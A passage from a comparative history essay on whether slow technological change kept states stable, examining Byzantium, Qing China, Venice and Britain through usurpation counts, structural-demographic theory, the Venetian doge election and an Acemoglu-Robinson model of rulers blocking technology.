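In *The Byzantine Republic* (2015), the historian Anthony Kaldellis takes Beck's idea further and argues that Byzantium was still the Roman republic, although a monarch governed it. Its people called their political community the *politeia*, the Greek equivalent of the Latin *res publica*, and regarded the emperor as its custodian, not its owner. Palaces and taxes belonged to the public. The people were sovereign, but they delegated everyday government to an emperor and could withdraw their consent. On this view, rebellion was a normal part of the system, and talk of emperors chosen by God was largely an attempt by insecure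 rulers to strengthen their position. The idea that the office belonged to the people would explain why the office was so strong and individual emperors so weak.

Kaldellis relies heavily on what happened when crowds turned against an emperor. In 1042 Michael V banished the popular empress Zoe, and the people of the capital rose and removed him. Over roughly seven centuries, Kaldellis finds only one emperor who defied the people and kept his throne by sending in troops, Justinian during the Nika riots of 532. But Davidson points out that emperors often suppressed smaller disturbances, and that nobody has offered a rule for telling a determined populace from a minor riot. Without such a rule, historians may call a crowd determined just because it won.

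Davidson's own figures also suggest a smaller role for the people. The army installed 23 of his 44 successful usurpers and palace coups installed 20, with some overlap, while popular action alone installed three. The crowd could still matter in a military revolt, because Byzantine troops broke through the city's defences only once without help from inside. *Byzantine Political Theory* (2019), a student thesis, objects that the people had no formal way to take part in politics and that soldiers and elites also helped to choose emperors.

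Mark Whittow, reviewing the book in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, admired it but thought Kaldellis gave religion too little weight. He also noted that historians now think Ottoman sultans and Ming emperors depended on public opinion more than scholars used to believe. Neither empire owed anything to the Roman republic, so this dependence may have been common in large premodern states. If so, it can't explain why Byzantium was unusually durable.

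However, the office could last without popular sovereignty, as long as almost everyone with an army wanted to be emperor in Constantinople and not something else. There is strong evidence that they did.

### How static Byzantium was

Most Byzantine farmers and soldiers used techniques that their great-grandparents would have recognised, but there were some important changes. Around 600 the cavalry adopted the stirrup, and armies began using a stone-thrower worked by men pulling on ropes. Both arrived close to the revolt of 602, but the mutineers' grievances were that the emperor Maurice had tried to cut their pay and then ordered them to spend the winter in enemy country beyond the Danube.

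The most famous invention was Greek fire, a burning liquid that sailors pumped through a tube onto enemy ships. According to tradition, a refugee from Syria brought it to Constantinople in the 670s. The government guarded the recipe so well that scholars still disagree about the ingredients. Greek fire helped defeat Arab fleets attacking the capital, and in 727 the government used it against a fleet of rebels from Greece. Greek fire therefore strengthened the existing order, partly because the government's enemies did not have it. The Byzantines seem to have later lost the knowledge or supplies they needed for it, since no account of the sieges of 1203–04 mentions the defenders using it.

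Silk production had similar political effects. In the 550s monks smuggled silkworm eggs into the empire, which had depended on silk imported through Persia. Emperors reserved the finest purple silks for the court and for gifts to foreign rulers, and regulated the private trade through guilds in the capital. The industry became valuable without giving any group the means to challenge the government.

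The biggest changes were in organisation, which falls outside the narrow definition of technology. After losing Syria and Egypt, emperors pulled their field armies back into Anatolia and settled them in districts that gradually became military provinces, or *themes*. Historians disagree about how quickly this happened. Soldiers who lived off local land and supplies were cheaper than a fully paid army, but the larger themes gave their generals enough men to seize the throne. Emperors later divided those themes. Constantine V, who fought his brother-in-law for the crown in the 740s, also built full-time regiments loyal to him.

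On the narrow definition, Byzantium was fairly static, but the security of its rulers varied enormously. Davidson finds that only two men ousted a senior emperor between Constantine's death in 337 and the revolt of 602, both of them members of the imperial family. That period lasted 265 years, as long as the Tokugawa shogunate. Lilie counts 31 usurpers among the 59 rulers between 602 and 1204. Technology changed slowly in both periods, so slow change can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that after 602 the empire was often fighting for its existence, with large armies stationed within reach of the capital.

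### What kept the state alive

Slow change in weapons helped Byzantium defend Constantinople. The city stood on a peninsula with water on three sides, and in the fifth century builders completed a double line of walls and a ditch across the landward side. These defences held against the Avars and Persians in 626, the Arabs in 717–18 and many later attackers. They stayed effective for so long because nobody developed a much better way to knock them down. This is good evidence that a lack of invention can preserve a political order when defence already has the advantage.

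Constantinople's walls mattered because so much of the state was inside them. The Byzantine government lost its richest provinces to the Arabs but kept its capital and survived. Persia had comparable weapons and faced the same enemy, but it lost its capital in 637, and its last king died while fleeing in 651.

The empire needed revenue as well as walls to survive and win back provinces. It kept a land tax and officials to collect it, which most of the western kingdoms gradually lost. It also minted a gold coin that stayed close to its original weight and purity from the fourth century to the eleventh. Tax income paid soldiers and bought off enemies when soldiers weren't enough. Diplomacy could even save an emperor from his own generals. Basil II survived a major revolt in the late 980s with troops from the ruler of Kyiv, who married Basil's sister in return.

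One case can't show how much each of these contributed. The walls and the site were much the same in 700, when the empire was struggling to survive, and in 1025, when it was the strongest power in the region, so they can explain why it avoided destruction but not why it recovered. The changes in the army and the ability to keep raising revenue are better candidates for explaining the recovery. Luck also played a part. An Ottoman sultan had been blockading Constantinople for years when the Central Asian conqueror Timur defeated and captured him in 1402, which gave the city another half-century.

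### The falls of 1204 and 1453

In 1204 the usual struggle for the throne helped destroy the state. Alexios III had overthrown and blinded his brother Isaac II in 1195. Isaac's son escaped to the west and promised the crusaders a huge payment if they restored his father. They did in 1203, but the new government couldn't raise the money. Another usurper murdered the son early the next year, and the crusaders took Constantinople for themselves. Lilie thinks they could hardly have succeeded without the power struggles that followed the death of Emperor Manuel I in 1180.

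The crusaders took Constantinople without a revolutionary weapon because its defenders were weak and divided. Venetian ships carried them into the harbour, where the walls were weaker, and they attacked from bridges slung from the masts. The Byzantine navy had decayed too badly to keep them out.

The empire restored in 1261 never regained its old revenue. Italian merchants controlled much of its trade, and from the 1340s rivals for the throne brought Turkish troops into their civil wars. By 1453 the emperor held little more than Constantinople and part of southern Greece. The city had perhaps 50,000 people, far fewer than it once had.

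Mehmed II arrived that April with perhaps 80,000 men and heavy cannon. Fewer than 10,000 men defended the walls. The largest gun fired stone balls weighing around half a tonne, but only a few times a day. The defenders filled the gaps each night with earth and timber, but on 29 May, after more than seven weeks, Ottoman troops broke in near a section that the guns had wrecked.

The cannon probably determined when the city fell. Mehmed's father had besieged it in 1422 with much less effective artillery and failed. Without the guns, a small garrison behind those walls might have held out again. But the Ottomans had better artillery partly because the Byzantines were poor. Orban, the Hungarian founder who cast the largest gun, had first offered his services to the emperor, who couldn't afford them. An emperor with the revenues of 1025 could have hired Orban, manned the walls properly and sent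 an army to relieve the city. Cannon can't explain why the empire had shrunk to little more than one city, since it had lost most of its territory before guns mattered.

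## Qing China: slow technological change, a growing population and rebellion

For most of the Qing dynasty, emperors were in more danger from poor villagers and from educated men who had failed to become officials than from generals, the main threat to Byzantine emperors.

The Manchus, a people from north-east of the Great Wall, captured Beijing in 1644 and ruled China as the Qing dynasty until 1912. After they defeated a revolt by three southern generals in 1681, China had about a century of internal peace, with only small local uprisings. Large revolts began in the late eighteenth century, and between 1850 and 1864 China went through the deadliest civil war in recorded history. Farming and weapons had changed fairly little in the meantime, but the population had roughly tripled.

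### More people, little more land and no more posts

*Economic trends in Qing China* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2026) gives these estimates for the first decade of the eighteenth century and for the 1840s. A *mu* is a fifteenth of a hectare, and a *jin* is about half a kilogram.

| | 1700s | 1840s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 138 | 412 | +199% |
| Farmland (millions of mu) | 886 | 1,265 | +43% |
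| Grain yield (jin per mu) | 272 | 321 | +18% |
| Grain per head (jin) | 1,240 | 650 | −48% |

Farmland per head fell from 6.4 mu to 3.1. Other estimates of farmland differ, but they also show a steep fall per head. *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that total farmland hardly grew between 1766 and 1812, while farmland per head fell from about 5 mu to 2.9.

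As early as 1709, the Kangxi emperor warned his officials that the people had lived in peace and multiplied but farmland had not kept up, according to *The land question in 21st century China*. He said that several families now farmed what had been one person's land. He was probably right to connect peace with population growth, in which case the dynasty's early success helped create its later difficulties.

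The number of official posts didn't grow. Orlandi and colleagues count 2,071 officials in 1764 and 1,949 in 1840. The Qing had taken over most of their administrative system from the previous dynasty, the Ming, and the number of provinces and counties stayed about the same. A county magistrate in 1840 was therefore responsible for far more people than his predecessor in 1700. The Qing changed their institutions unusually little, and this made the country harder to govern.

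### New crops and busier markets

Qing China was technologically static only in a loose sense. Maize and sweet potatoes, American crops introduced under the Ming, spread widely under the Qing and grew on hillsides and dry soils where rice would not. Farmers also gave more of their land to cotton, tobacco, sugarcane and peanuts, largely for sale. *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2017) cites an estimate that the share of farm output reaching the market rose from about 17% in the early Qing to 20.7% after 1840. Market towns multiplied around the lower Yangzi, and private firms took over much of the iron industry after the government lifted its ban on them.

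Chinese ironworkers had once smelted with coke, and textile workers had used machinery, but both techniques fell into disuse under the Ming and the Qing. Industrial output grew only about as fast as the population.

Average grain yields rose from 266 jin per mu in 1685 to 326 in 1850, or about 0.12% a year, while the population grew by about 0.7% a year. Chinese farmers were improving their methods, but yields rose at roughly a sixth of the rate needed to feed everyone equally well from the same land.

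The new crops were also one reason there were so many people to feed. Deng and Sun, in *China's extraordinary population expansion and its determinants during the qing period, 1644-1911*, consider them alongside the supply of farmland, government help for migrants and disaster relief. It is hard to say how much each contributed, but migrants certainly used maize and sweet potatoes to settle hill country that had been nearly empty, and some of that country later rebelled.

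### How population growth can lead to revolt

*Structural-demographic theory* is an attempt to explain why large agrarian states break down every few centuries. The sociologist Jack Goldstone set it out in a 1991 book about revolutions in England, France, Turkey and China. Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist, and the historian Sergey Nefedov developed it in *Secular Cycles* (2009).

The process begins in a period of order, when the population grows faster than farm output. Land per head shrinks, food becomes more expensive, wages fall, and the poor have more reason to rebel. Meanwhile, some families profit from cheap labour and growing trade, and they educate their sons for government posts. The number of posts stays about the same, so more of these sons fail to get one. In the theory, this is *elite overproduction*. It matters because poor farmers rarely organise a large revolt by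 themselves, and educated men with a grievance can lead them.

The state's costs also rise with the population, but impoverished villagers can't pay much more tax and the rich resist paying it. Eventually the government can't feed people in a famine or pay enough soldiers, and a revolt it would once have crushed grows beyond its control. Turchin, in *Research Framework*, follows Goldstone in comparing this to an earthquake. Pressure builds slowly and fairly predictably, but the event that releases it, such as a drought or a lost war, may come at almost any time.

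A small invented kingdom shows how this works without any change in technology. Its farms produce 10,000 sacks of grain a year, however many people work them. Each person needs 4 sacks to survive, and the state needs 1 sack per person for soldiers, courts and granaries. There are 10 official posts, and 2% of the people are educated enough to want one. In the last column, a new crop raises the harvest by half.

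| | 1,000 people | 2,000 people | 3,000 people, with the new crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest (sacks) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Grain per head | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Grain left after everyone has eaten | 6,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Grain the state needs | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Candidates for 10 posts | 20 | 40 | 60 |

With 1,000 people, the kingdom can lose a fifth of its harvest and still have 3,000 sacks left after feeding everyone and paying for the state. With 2,000 people, the same bad harvest leaves just enough to keep everyone alive and nothing to pay the soldiers. At the Qing rate of growth, the population takes about a century to double.

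The new crop postpones the crisis by about 58 years, the time it takes the population to grow by another half. But by then six candidates compete for every post instead of four. If harvests grew as fast as the population, hunger would never become a problem, but the competition for posts would be just as bad. Only the government could fix that, by creating more posts or finding other careers for educated men.

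### Failed candidates

The Qing chose most of their senior officials through a series of examinations. Candidates who passed a provincial examination could go on to the metropolitan one in Beijing, and success there led to the highest degree, the *jinshi*. The number of men taking the metropolitan examination rose from 2,500 in 1691 to 6,000 in 1850, while the pass rate fell from 6.2% to 3.5%.

This differs slightly from a clear case of elite overproduction, because the number of candidates had not grown for a century. There had already been 5,993 in 1742, and the pass rate fell after that because the court awarded fewer degrees, 209 instead of 310. Crowding was worse in the lower-level provincial examinations. In Beijing, the number of provincial candidates increased from 6,000 in 1654 to 10,000 in 1748 and 13,000 in 1874, when only 1.8% passed.

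The government made matters worse by selling degrees rather than raising taxes, which it kept low on principle. It sold more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850. Buyers gained a claim to official status, but there were few jobs for them. The share of officials who had bought their qualifications rose from 22% in 1764 to just over half by 1871, so men who had studied for years also saw others pay to get ahead of them.

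### The White Lotus and the Taiping

The first very large revolt on the mainland broke out in the mid-1790s, in the hills where Hubei, Sichuan and Shaanxi meet. Many people there were recent migrants who lived on maize and other hill crops. The rebels followed the White Lotus, a religious movement that expected a saviour to come and end the present age. The government took until 1804 to defeat them and spent around 53 million *taels* (a tael was roughly 37 grams of silver), nearly emptying its treasury. No dependable count of the dead exists. A commonly repeated figure of 100,000 leaves out soldiers and villagers and covers only rebels.

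The Taiping Rebellion was much larger. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, belonged to the Hakka, a minority in the south, and had failed the civil examinations four times. After reading a Christian tract, he came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His cousin Hong Rengan, another leader, had failed the examinations five times, and many of the men around them had failed at least once. Farmers, miners and charcoal burners filled their armies. In 1853 they captured Nanjing and made it the capital of a rival state, which lasted until 1864.

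Textbooks usually put the deaths at 20 to 30 million, as Macmillan's *The Crisis Within* does. Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) cites a much higher estimate by Cao Shuji, a historian of China's population, of 70 million, or about one person in six. Nobody counted the dead at the time, so any total depends on uncertain estimates of the affected provinces' populations before and after the war.

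Other revolts overlapped with this one. The Nian rebels fought in the north from the early 1850s to 1868. Muslim uprisings in the north-west, known as the Dungan revolts, may have reduced the population by another 21 million.

The dynasty survived all the rebellions, but it had to let provincial leaders raise their own armies, and those leaders kept much of their new power afterwards. The share of provincial governors who were Manchus fell from 26.5% before the Taiping Rebellion to 16.2% after it. The court still appointed governors but could no longer control them as easily. Similar drift weakened Egypt's Old Kingdom.

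### How well the theory fits

Orlandi and colleagues tested the theory on the whole dynasty. They built a "political stress index" by multiplying three measures together:

political stress = popular hardship × elite competition × fiscal distress.

They measured hardship by the number of people per unit of farmland, elite competition by the number of people per *jinshi* degree awarded, and fiscal distress by the government's deficit as a share of its revenue. They multiplied the three measures to reflect the idea that each pressure makes the others more dangerous, so the index rises eightfold if all three double.

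They compared this index with the amount of internal war in each of the 28 decades from 1640 to 1910, using a list of 57 conflicts. The index accounted for about half of the variation between decades. It also helped to predict internal war ten years later, even after they allowed for wars already under way. Droughts, famines and foreign wars had no significant relationship with internal war. The eighteenth century also had serious droughts, but the government still had working granaries and could cope with them.

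There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The index and the wars both rose over the dynasty, and any two rising series tend to correlate. The data cover only twenty-eight decades, and many values are interpolated from scattered records. The smoothing method uses later values as well as earlier ones, which weakens the claim that the index rose first. Two of the three measures also have population in the numerator, so the index largely counts population growth twice.

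Fiscal distress poses a different problem because wars cause deficits. The Taiping war cost the government more than 290 million taels, and foreign wars added indemnities. The index therefore partly reflects the effects of revolt and foreign pressure, and the regression can't cleanly separate these from the causes. The ten-year lag helps only partly, since many of the wars lasted longer.

The theory fits the timing of the Taiping Rebellion better than that of the White Lotus revolt. In the theory, state finances weaken before a rebellion. But the Qing government usually took in more than it spent before 1840, and its finances were still fairly healthy when the White Lotus revolt began. The revolt then damaged them. The theory's other two pressures, land shortage and elite competition, were already severe by the 1790s.

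The dynasty's collapse in 1911–12 is also awkward for the theory, because the index had by then fallen from its 1840s peak. By 1890 the pass rate in the metropolitan examination had recovered to 5.5%, and the huge loss of life had eased the pressure on land. Orlandi and colleagues reply that the index never returned to its early levels and that relief came too late for a state also facing strong foreign enemies. That is plausible, but it means the theory explains the rebellions much better than the collapse.

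A broader objection is that the theory is too flexible. Pressure can end in revolution, civil war or successful reform, and almost anything can be the trigger. Russia had similar pressures in the 1850s but avoided a civil war, partly because its government introduced major reforms. A theory may fit many cases because it rules out very little, though Goldstone (2017), in *Demographic Structural Theory*, counts it as a success when other scholars can apply a theory to cases its author never anticipated. The Qing study does at least claim that pressure would rise before revolts became common, which could have turned out to be false.

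### Did people really get poorer?

The first step of the theory requires living standards to fall, and the economist Thomas Rawski argued in 2025 that nobody has shown that they did in China. Many historians describe the eighteenth century as prosperous. Rawski thought the estimates of population, land and yields were too uncertain to establish any trend. For example, Cao's recent work puts the population at 185 million in 1680, far above most other estimates. If the population was about that high in 1700, and every other figure is also wrong in the direction that favors a rise, grain per head could have risen slightly, from 764 jin to 777.

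Broadberry and colleagues reply that these errors are unlikely to occur together. Rawski's calculation combines far more people in 1700 with much less farmland, although more people would have needed more land. They add that land and population were almost perfectly correlated over the period, but this is weak evidence because it mainly shows that both grew. Their main point is still sound, because Rawski needs several large errors at once just to make the trend flat. A fall is therefore much more likely than a rise.

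Most other evidence also points to a fall. In 1738 an unskilled labourer in Beijing, Canton or the Suzhou area earned about 1.7 times what a family needed for a bare living, and by 1850 he earned just enough. Four out of five studies of life expectancy found a decline. The exception was a study of the Qing nobility, who were not typical of the population. Evidence from heights is less clear, because the decline appears mainly among people born after the mid-nineteenth century.

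Even if Cao is right about 1680, the population more than doubled between then and the 1840s. The pressure that the theory relies on would then have increased less, but it would still have increased.

### A long peace and old weapons

Slow progress in farming left the Qing exposed to population growth. Their weapons also improved slowly, but for a different reason, according to *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) by Tonio Andrade, a historian at Emory University. He argues that the Chinese improved their weapons when they fought often and stopped when wars became rare. He rejects the old view that Confucian scholars held back China's armies because they despised war.

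His evidence includes a count of wars. China and Europe fought wars about equally often from 1300 to 1750, and then China entered what he calls "the great Qing peace", according to Reed College's summary. He dates a mild period of military stagnation to 1450–1550 and a serious one to 1760–1839, according to Bookish Asia. Both came during long periods of peace and Chinese dominance.

Andrade also thinks that some apparent backwardness was sensible. Chinese guns remained lighter than European ones into the sixteenth century, but Chinese cities had earthen walls too thick for any cannon of the time to knock down, so gunmakers concentrated on weapons for shooting at people. In the seventeenth century, Chinese forces could still match Dutch and Russian ones, although these encounters were too small to show how large armies would have compared.

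The Qing still fought often after 1760. They fought in the Jinchuan highlands in the 1770s, sent a large army to Taiwan in 1787–88, fought the Gurkhas of Nepal twice, and then spent a decade fighting the White Lotus rebellion. But none of these enemies had better guns than the Qing. Europe's record also suggests that the frequency of war is not enough to explain improvements in weapons. Hoffman reports that the main European powers were at war 71% of the time in 1550–1600 and only 29% in 1750–1800, when their lead was growing. His model, in which improvement depends on how much well-matched rivals spend on war, fits both regions better than a count of wars.

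With that change, Andrade's argument is convincing. As in Tokugawa Japan, security came first and military stagnation followed. But in China, stagnation did not preserve internal peace, since the White Lotus revolt broke out during it.

### The Opium War

British merchants sold large amounts of Indian opium in China, where it was illegal, and paying for it drained silver out of the country. In 1839 the Qing government seized and destroyed the merchants' stocks at Canton, and Britain responded by sending a fleet.

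The war showed how far China had fallen behind. Many Qing soldiers still carried matchlocks, bows or spears. British steamships could tow heavily armed sailing ships up rivers against wind and current, so forts that guarded the usual approaches were of little use. In 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangzi, which let them cut off grain shipments to Beijing. The Qing made peace that August, eleven years before Perry reached Japan. The Treaty of Nanjing required them to cede Hong Kong, open five ports and pay a large indemnity.

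This outside shock can't have started the Qing's internal troubles, because the White Lotus revolt had come more than forty years earlier and population pressure had been building for over a century. Defeat probably made the Taiping Rebellion more likely, though, by draining the government's silver, damaging its prestige and disrupting trade in the south, where the rebellion began.

Chinese armies began to modernise again once they had dangerous enemies. China Research Center's *The Gunpowder Age*, a summary of Andrade's book, describes this as a quick return to China's older habit of military innovation, which supports his view that peace had interrupted that habit. The government built arsenals and a modern navy from the 1860s, but Japan, which had modernised over the same years, defeated China in 1895.

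The Qing dynasty lasted seventy years after its first defeat by Britain, while the Tokugawa shogunate fell within fifteen years of Perry's arrival. One reason may be that Qing governors in 1842, unlike the lords of Satsuma and Chōshū, served at the emperor's pleasure and had no hereditary armies. By 1911 the court had much less control over the provinces.

Technology was changing quickly by then, and it played a direct part in the dynasty's fall. In 1911 people in Sichuan protested against a plan to nationalise local railway projects and hand control to foreign banks. While the government was suppressing the protests, soldiers rebelled at Wuchang, on the Yangzi. They belonged to the New Army, which the Qing had given modern equipment and training to save the dynasty. Province after province broke away, and in February 1912 the last emperor, aged six, abdicated.

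## Venice and Britain: stable states with changing technology

Technology changed slowly in Tokugawa Japan, pharaonic Egypt, Byzantium and most of Qing China, so their histories can't show whether their stability depended on slow change. States whose technology changed considerably are a better test. The Venetian Republic was inventive by premodern standards and lasted about a thousand years. Britain has kept the same basic constitution since 1689, even though it has since become the first industrial country.

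### New wealth and a closed council

Venice became independent of the Byzantine Empire in the ninth century. Its head of state, the doge, held office for life, and most of the early doges came from three families. Puga and Trefler (2014) argue in *International Trade and Institutional Change* that merchants who grew rich from trade with the eastern Mediterranean gradually took power from the doge. In 1032 a silk merchant became doge, and later doges stopped naming their successors. In 1172 a mob killed Doge Vitale Michiel II after a disastrous naval expedition, and the leading families set up a parliament, the Great Council, to control later doges.

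Trade also brought new families into the council. One reason was the *colleganza*, a contract in which an investor paid for the goods on a voyage and usually took three-quarters of the profit, while a travelling merchant took the rest. The investor bore any loss of capital, so a merchant with no money could grow rich. Between the 1260s and the 1290s, 50 new families won seats and 47 of the original 162 lost all of theirs.

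In 1297 the established families began to close the council. By 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had been members could join. The old families headed off opposition by admitting likely opponents before membership closed. Of the 257 families on the council in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closing. The nobles then reserved the best trade for themselves. The state took over the galleys that carried silk, spices and cash, and let only nobles bid to operate them. Commoners took part in 27% of the surviving colleganza contracts from 1310 to 1323, but they appear in only one of the 34 from 1324 to 1342.

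All this provoked the worst internal violence in Venice between 976 and 1797. Twelve conspirators forced their way into the council chamber in 1300, and an armed rising nearly succeeded in 1310. The government responded by creating the Council of Ten, a secretive security committee that soon had its own police. The Ten executed the leaders of another plot in 1328, and in 1355 they beheaded a doge, Marin Falier, who had tried to overthrow the Great Council. The hereditary Great Council then governed for more than four centuries without a serious challenge from inside the city.

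New wealth had strengthened outsiders and upset a political settlement, much as new technology does in the argument from maturity. But most of this wealth came from reopened sea routes, trading privileges in Byzantine ports and better contracts. The compass, which made winter voyages safer, came into common use only around 1300, probably too late to explain much of the turnover on the council.

### Electing a doge by lot

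From 1268 to 1797 the Venetians elected their doge by a ten-round procedure. *Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007) analyses it mathematically. Council members aged 30 or over drew lots to pick 30 men, and a second draw reduced the 30 to nine. Those nine elected 40 men, who were reduced by lot to 12. The 12 elected 25, who were reduced by lot to nine. The nine elected 45, who were reduced by lot to 11. The 11 elected a final college of 41, who chose the doge by at least 25 votes.

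Nobody could know in advance who would be in the final college, so its members were hard to bribe. The procedure also gave minorities some leverage. The first group of nine needed seven votes to elect anyone, so a faction with three of the nine could make the others negotiate. If 480 voters are split between two factions and nobody changes sides, Mowbray and Gollmann's formula gives a faction of 138 (29%) about an even chance of getting at least three of the nine places.

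Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, also thinks the rules may have helped keep the republic stable by sharing power more fairly. That is plausible, but power was shared within a small circle, since 70 of the 75 doges elected this way came from families that had seats in 1297. Other Venetians seem to have removed only two of the 75 from office, Falier and Francesco Foscari, whom the Ten forced to resign in 1457.

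The doges may have been safe partly because their office was hardly worth seizing. A new doge had to sign a promise listing the limits on his power. According to History Walks Venice's *The Doge*, the earliest promises were about a dozen pages long, and the last doge's was more than three hundred.

### Ships, glass and print

Venetian craftsmen were especially inventive in the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries, after the violent period had ended. The Arsenal, the state shipyard, built large merchant galleys and later warships with heavy guns. Glassmakers on the island of Murano developed *cristallo*, an unusually clear glass, around 1450. A German printer set up the city's first press in 1469, and by 1500 Venice was the leading centre of printing in Europe. In 1474 the government passed a law that gave inventors of new devices ten years' protection from imitators.

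The nobles did restrict some techniques. For example, they forbade glassmakers to take their skills abroad, to keep the profits in Venice. But they had little reason to fear the inventions themselves, because a commoner who grew rich from glass or books still couldn't sit on the Great Council.

Venice is only a moderately strong counterexample. Its technology changed slowly by modern standards, and it fell behind much of western Europe during its last two centuries, which were politically quiet. It was also less peaceful abroad than at home. Crete, a Venetian colony until the seventeenth century, revolted repeatedly.

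The republic ended in May 1797. Napoleon's army had overrun its mainland territory, he demanded a democratic government, and the Great Council voted to dissolve itself. As History Walks Venice's *The Fall of the Republic* (2025) explains, membership of the council was hereditary, so no new council could legitimately take its place. The French had a far larger army but no revolutionary weapon, and Venice had let its own forces decay.

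### Machines and votes in Britain

Britain is a much harder test of the slow-technology explanation, because its technology changed faster than that of any earlier state. In 1688–89 Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II and limited the powers of the Crown. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006) reproduces estimates of industrial output per person on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Britain's figure was 10 in 1750, 16 in 1800, 64 in 1860 and 115 in 1913. China's fell from 8 to 3 over the same period.

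Factories and railways enriched manufacturers and drew workers into towns such as Manchester, which had no member of Parliament of its own until 1832. Paul Tucker, formerly of the Bank of England, argues in *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power* (Engelsberg Ideas) that the factory system also helped workers to organise. They won rights as a group, then used them to press for the vote.

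The landowners who controlled Parliament gave way in stages. The Reform Act of 1832 moved seats from tiny boroughs to industrial towns and gave more middle-class men the vote. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, tariffs that had kept grain prices high for the benefit of landowners. Further Reform Acts in 1867 and 1884 extended the vote to many workers, first in the towns and then in the countryside. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, and women gained the vote on equal terms with men in 1928.

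Britain kept the Crown, Parliament and the courts while power passed from a few thousand landed families to a mass electorate. Some of this change happened gradually, such as the decline of the monarch's influence over ministers, but Parliament made the largest changes openly, by passing laws.

Britain often reformed under pressure. In 1831 the Lords rejected an earlier version of the first Reform Act, and rioters burned down part of central Bristol. *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025), a commentary on Acemoglu's work, describes political change as a bargain between elites and citizens in which credible threats matter. British reform looks much like that, so some of the disorder was part of how the constitution survived.

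### The Luddites and Ireland

The Luddite movement is the clearest case of new machinery causing unrest in Britain. From 1811 to 1816, textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England smashed machines they blamed for low wages and lost work. High food prices and a wartime slump in trade made their position worse. The government sent thousands of troops, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The Luddites frightened the government but never came close to overthrowing it.

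The authorities also used force against people who wanted the vote. In 1819 cavalry charged a peaceful crowd in Manchester, killing at least 15 people. In 1839 soldiers at Newport in Wales killed about 20 Chartists, members of a mass movement for votes for all men.

Ireland was far more violent. A rebellion in 1798 cost at least 10,000 lives and perhaps several times as many. About a million people died in the famine of 1845–52, when the government in London provided far too little relief even though Britain had the world's leading industrial economy. Most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922 after a guerrilla war, and the later conflict in Northern Ireland killed about 3,500 people.

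These conflicts were mainly about land, religion and British rule. Apart from the area around Belfast, Ireland had little modern industry, so the least industrial part of the kingdom was also the least stable. We would expect the opposite if new technology caused most upheaval, but Ireland was also a conquered country, so comparing it with England is a poor test. The timing within Great Britain also suggests that technology was not the main cause, because the last serious attempt to seize the throne by force ended at the battle of Culloden in 1746, before there were many factories.

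| | Venice, 1297–1797 | Britain since 1689 |
|---|---|---|
| State survival | High until the French conquest | High, but most of Ireland left |
| Institutional continuity | High, though the doge lost power | High in form, with a large shift of power to voters |
| Ruler security | High after 1355 | High, with no monarch overthrown |
| Internal peace | High in the city after 1355, lower in the colonies | Fairly high in Great Britain after 1746, low in Ireland |

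### Why some rulers block new technology

British landowners could have done much more to obstruct industry. Acemoglu and Robinson offer a model of why they didn't, and why the rulers of Russia and Austria did.

In the model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology, which can include legal and economic reforms. It would multiply the country's output by *α* at no cost. The citizens then decide whether to replace him. Any challenger would adopt the technology, so a ruler who blocks it gives people a reason to remove him. But removing him has a cost, which varies by chance. On average it is *μ* if he has adopted the technology and *γμ* if he has blocked it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that *γ* is at least 1, so adopting never makes him harder to remove. It may make him easier to remove, for example by enriching his rivals or causing trouble in regions where he has few troops.

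The ruler's chance of keeping power is ½ + *μ* if he adopts the technology and ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1) if he blocks it, with neither allowed to go below 0 or above 1. His tax revenue rises with output, so he adopts the technology when

*α* × (½ + *μ*) ≥ ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1).

As an invented example, suppose the technology raises output by 10% (*α* = 1.1) and a ruler who blocks it is three times as hard to remove (*γ* = 3).

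| Ruler's advantage (*μ*) | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | The same, times 1.1 for higher revenue | Chance of keeping power if he blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 40% | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.77 | 100% | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.10 | 100% | Adopts |

A ruler with no advantage over his challengers adopts the technology because people would be more likely to remove him if he refused. A ruler with an advantage of 0.2 is completely safe if he blocks it, and the 10% more revenue he would get from adopting it isn't worth a 30% risk of losing everything. A ruler with an advantage of 0.5 is safe either way, so he adopts it for the extra revenue. With these figures, rulers block the technology only if their advantage is between about 0.08 and 0.41.

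In the extended model, rulers are more likely to block change if they gain a lot from office beyond ordinary taxes, and less likely to if a more advanced country might invade.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the nineteenth-century United States as an example of strong political competition. They think Britain's aristocracy, by contrast, was secure in power because it could make concessions slowly and the House of Lords protected its interests. Many aristocrats also had money in trade. Germany's landowners opposed industry at first, but mostly accepted it after allying with industrialists in the second half of the century.

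Russia and Austria are the examples in the middle. Their rulers feared revolution, and their nobles profited from serfs or other dependent peasants. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to allow a steam railway in case it brought revolution. Russia's government changed course after losing the Crimean War in 1856 and began to industrialise. Revolution followed in 1905. Japan also changed course under foreign threat. On this account, the Tokugawa shoguns had held back change to make their regime last, and their restrictions on gunsmiths would be one example.

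Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations "necessarily speculative". There is good evidence that the Russian and Austrian rulers feared what railways and factories would do. But nobody has measured each ruler's security separately from his policy on technology. A tsar who personally appointed every minister might seem more secure than a British duke, but it is too easy to judge him less secure once we know that he blocked railways.

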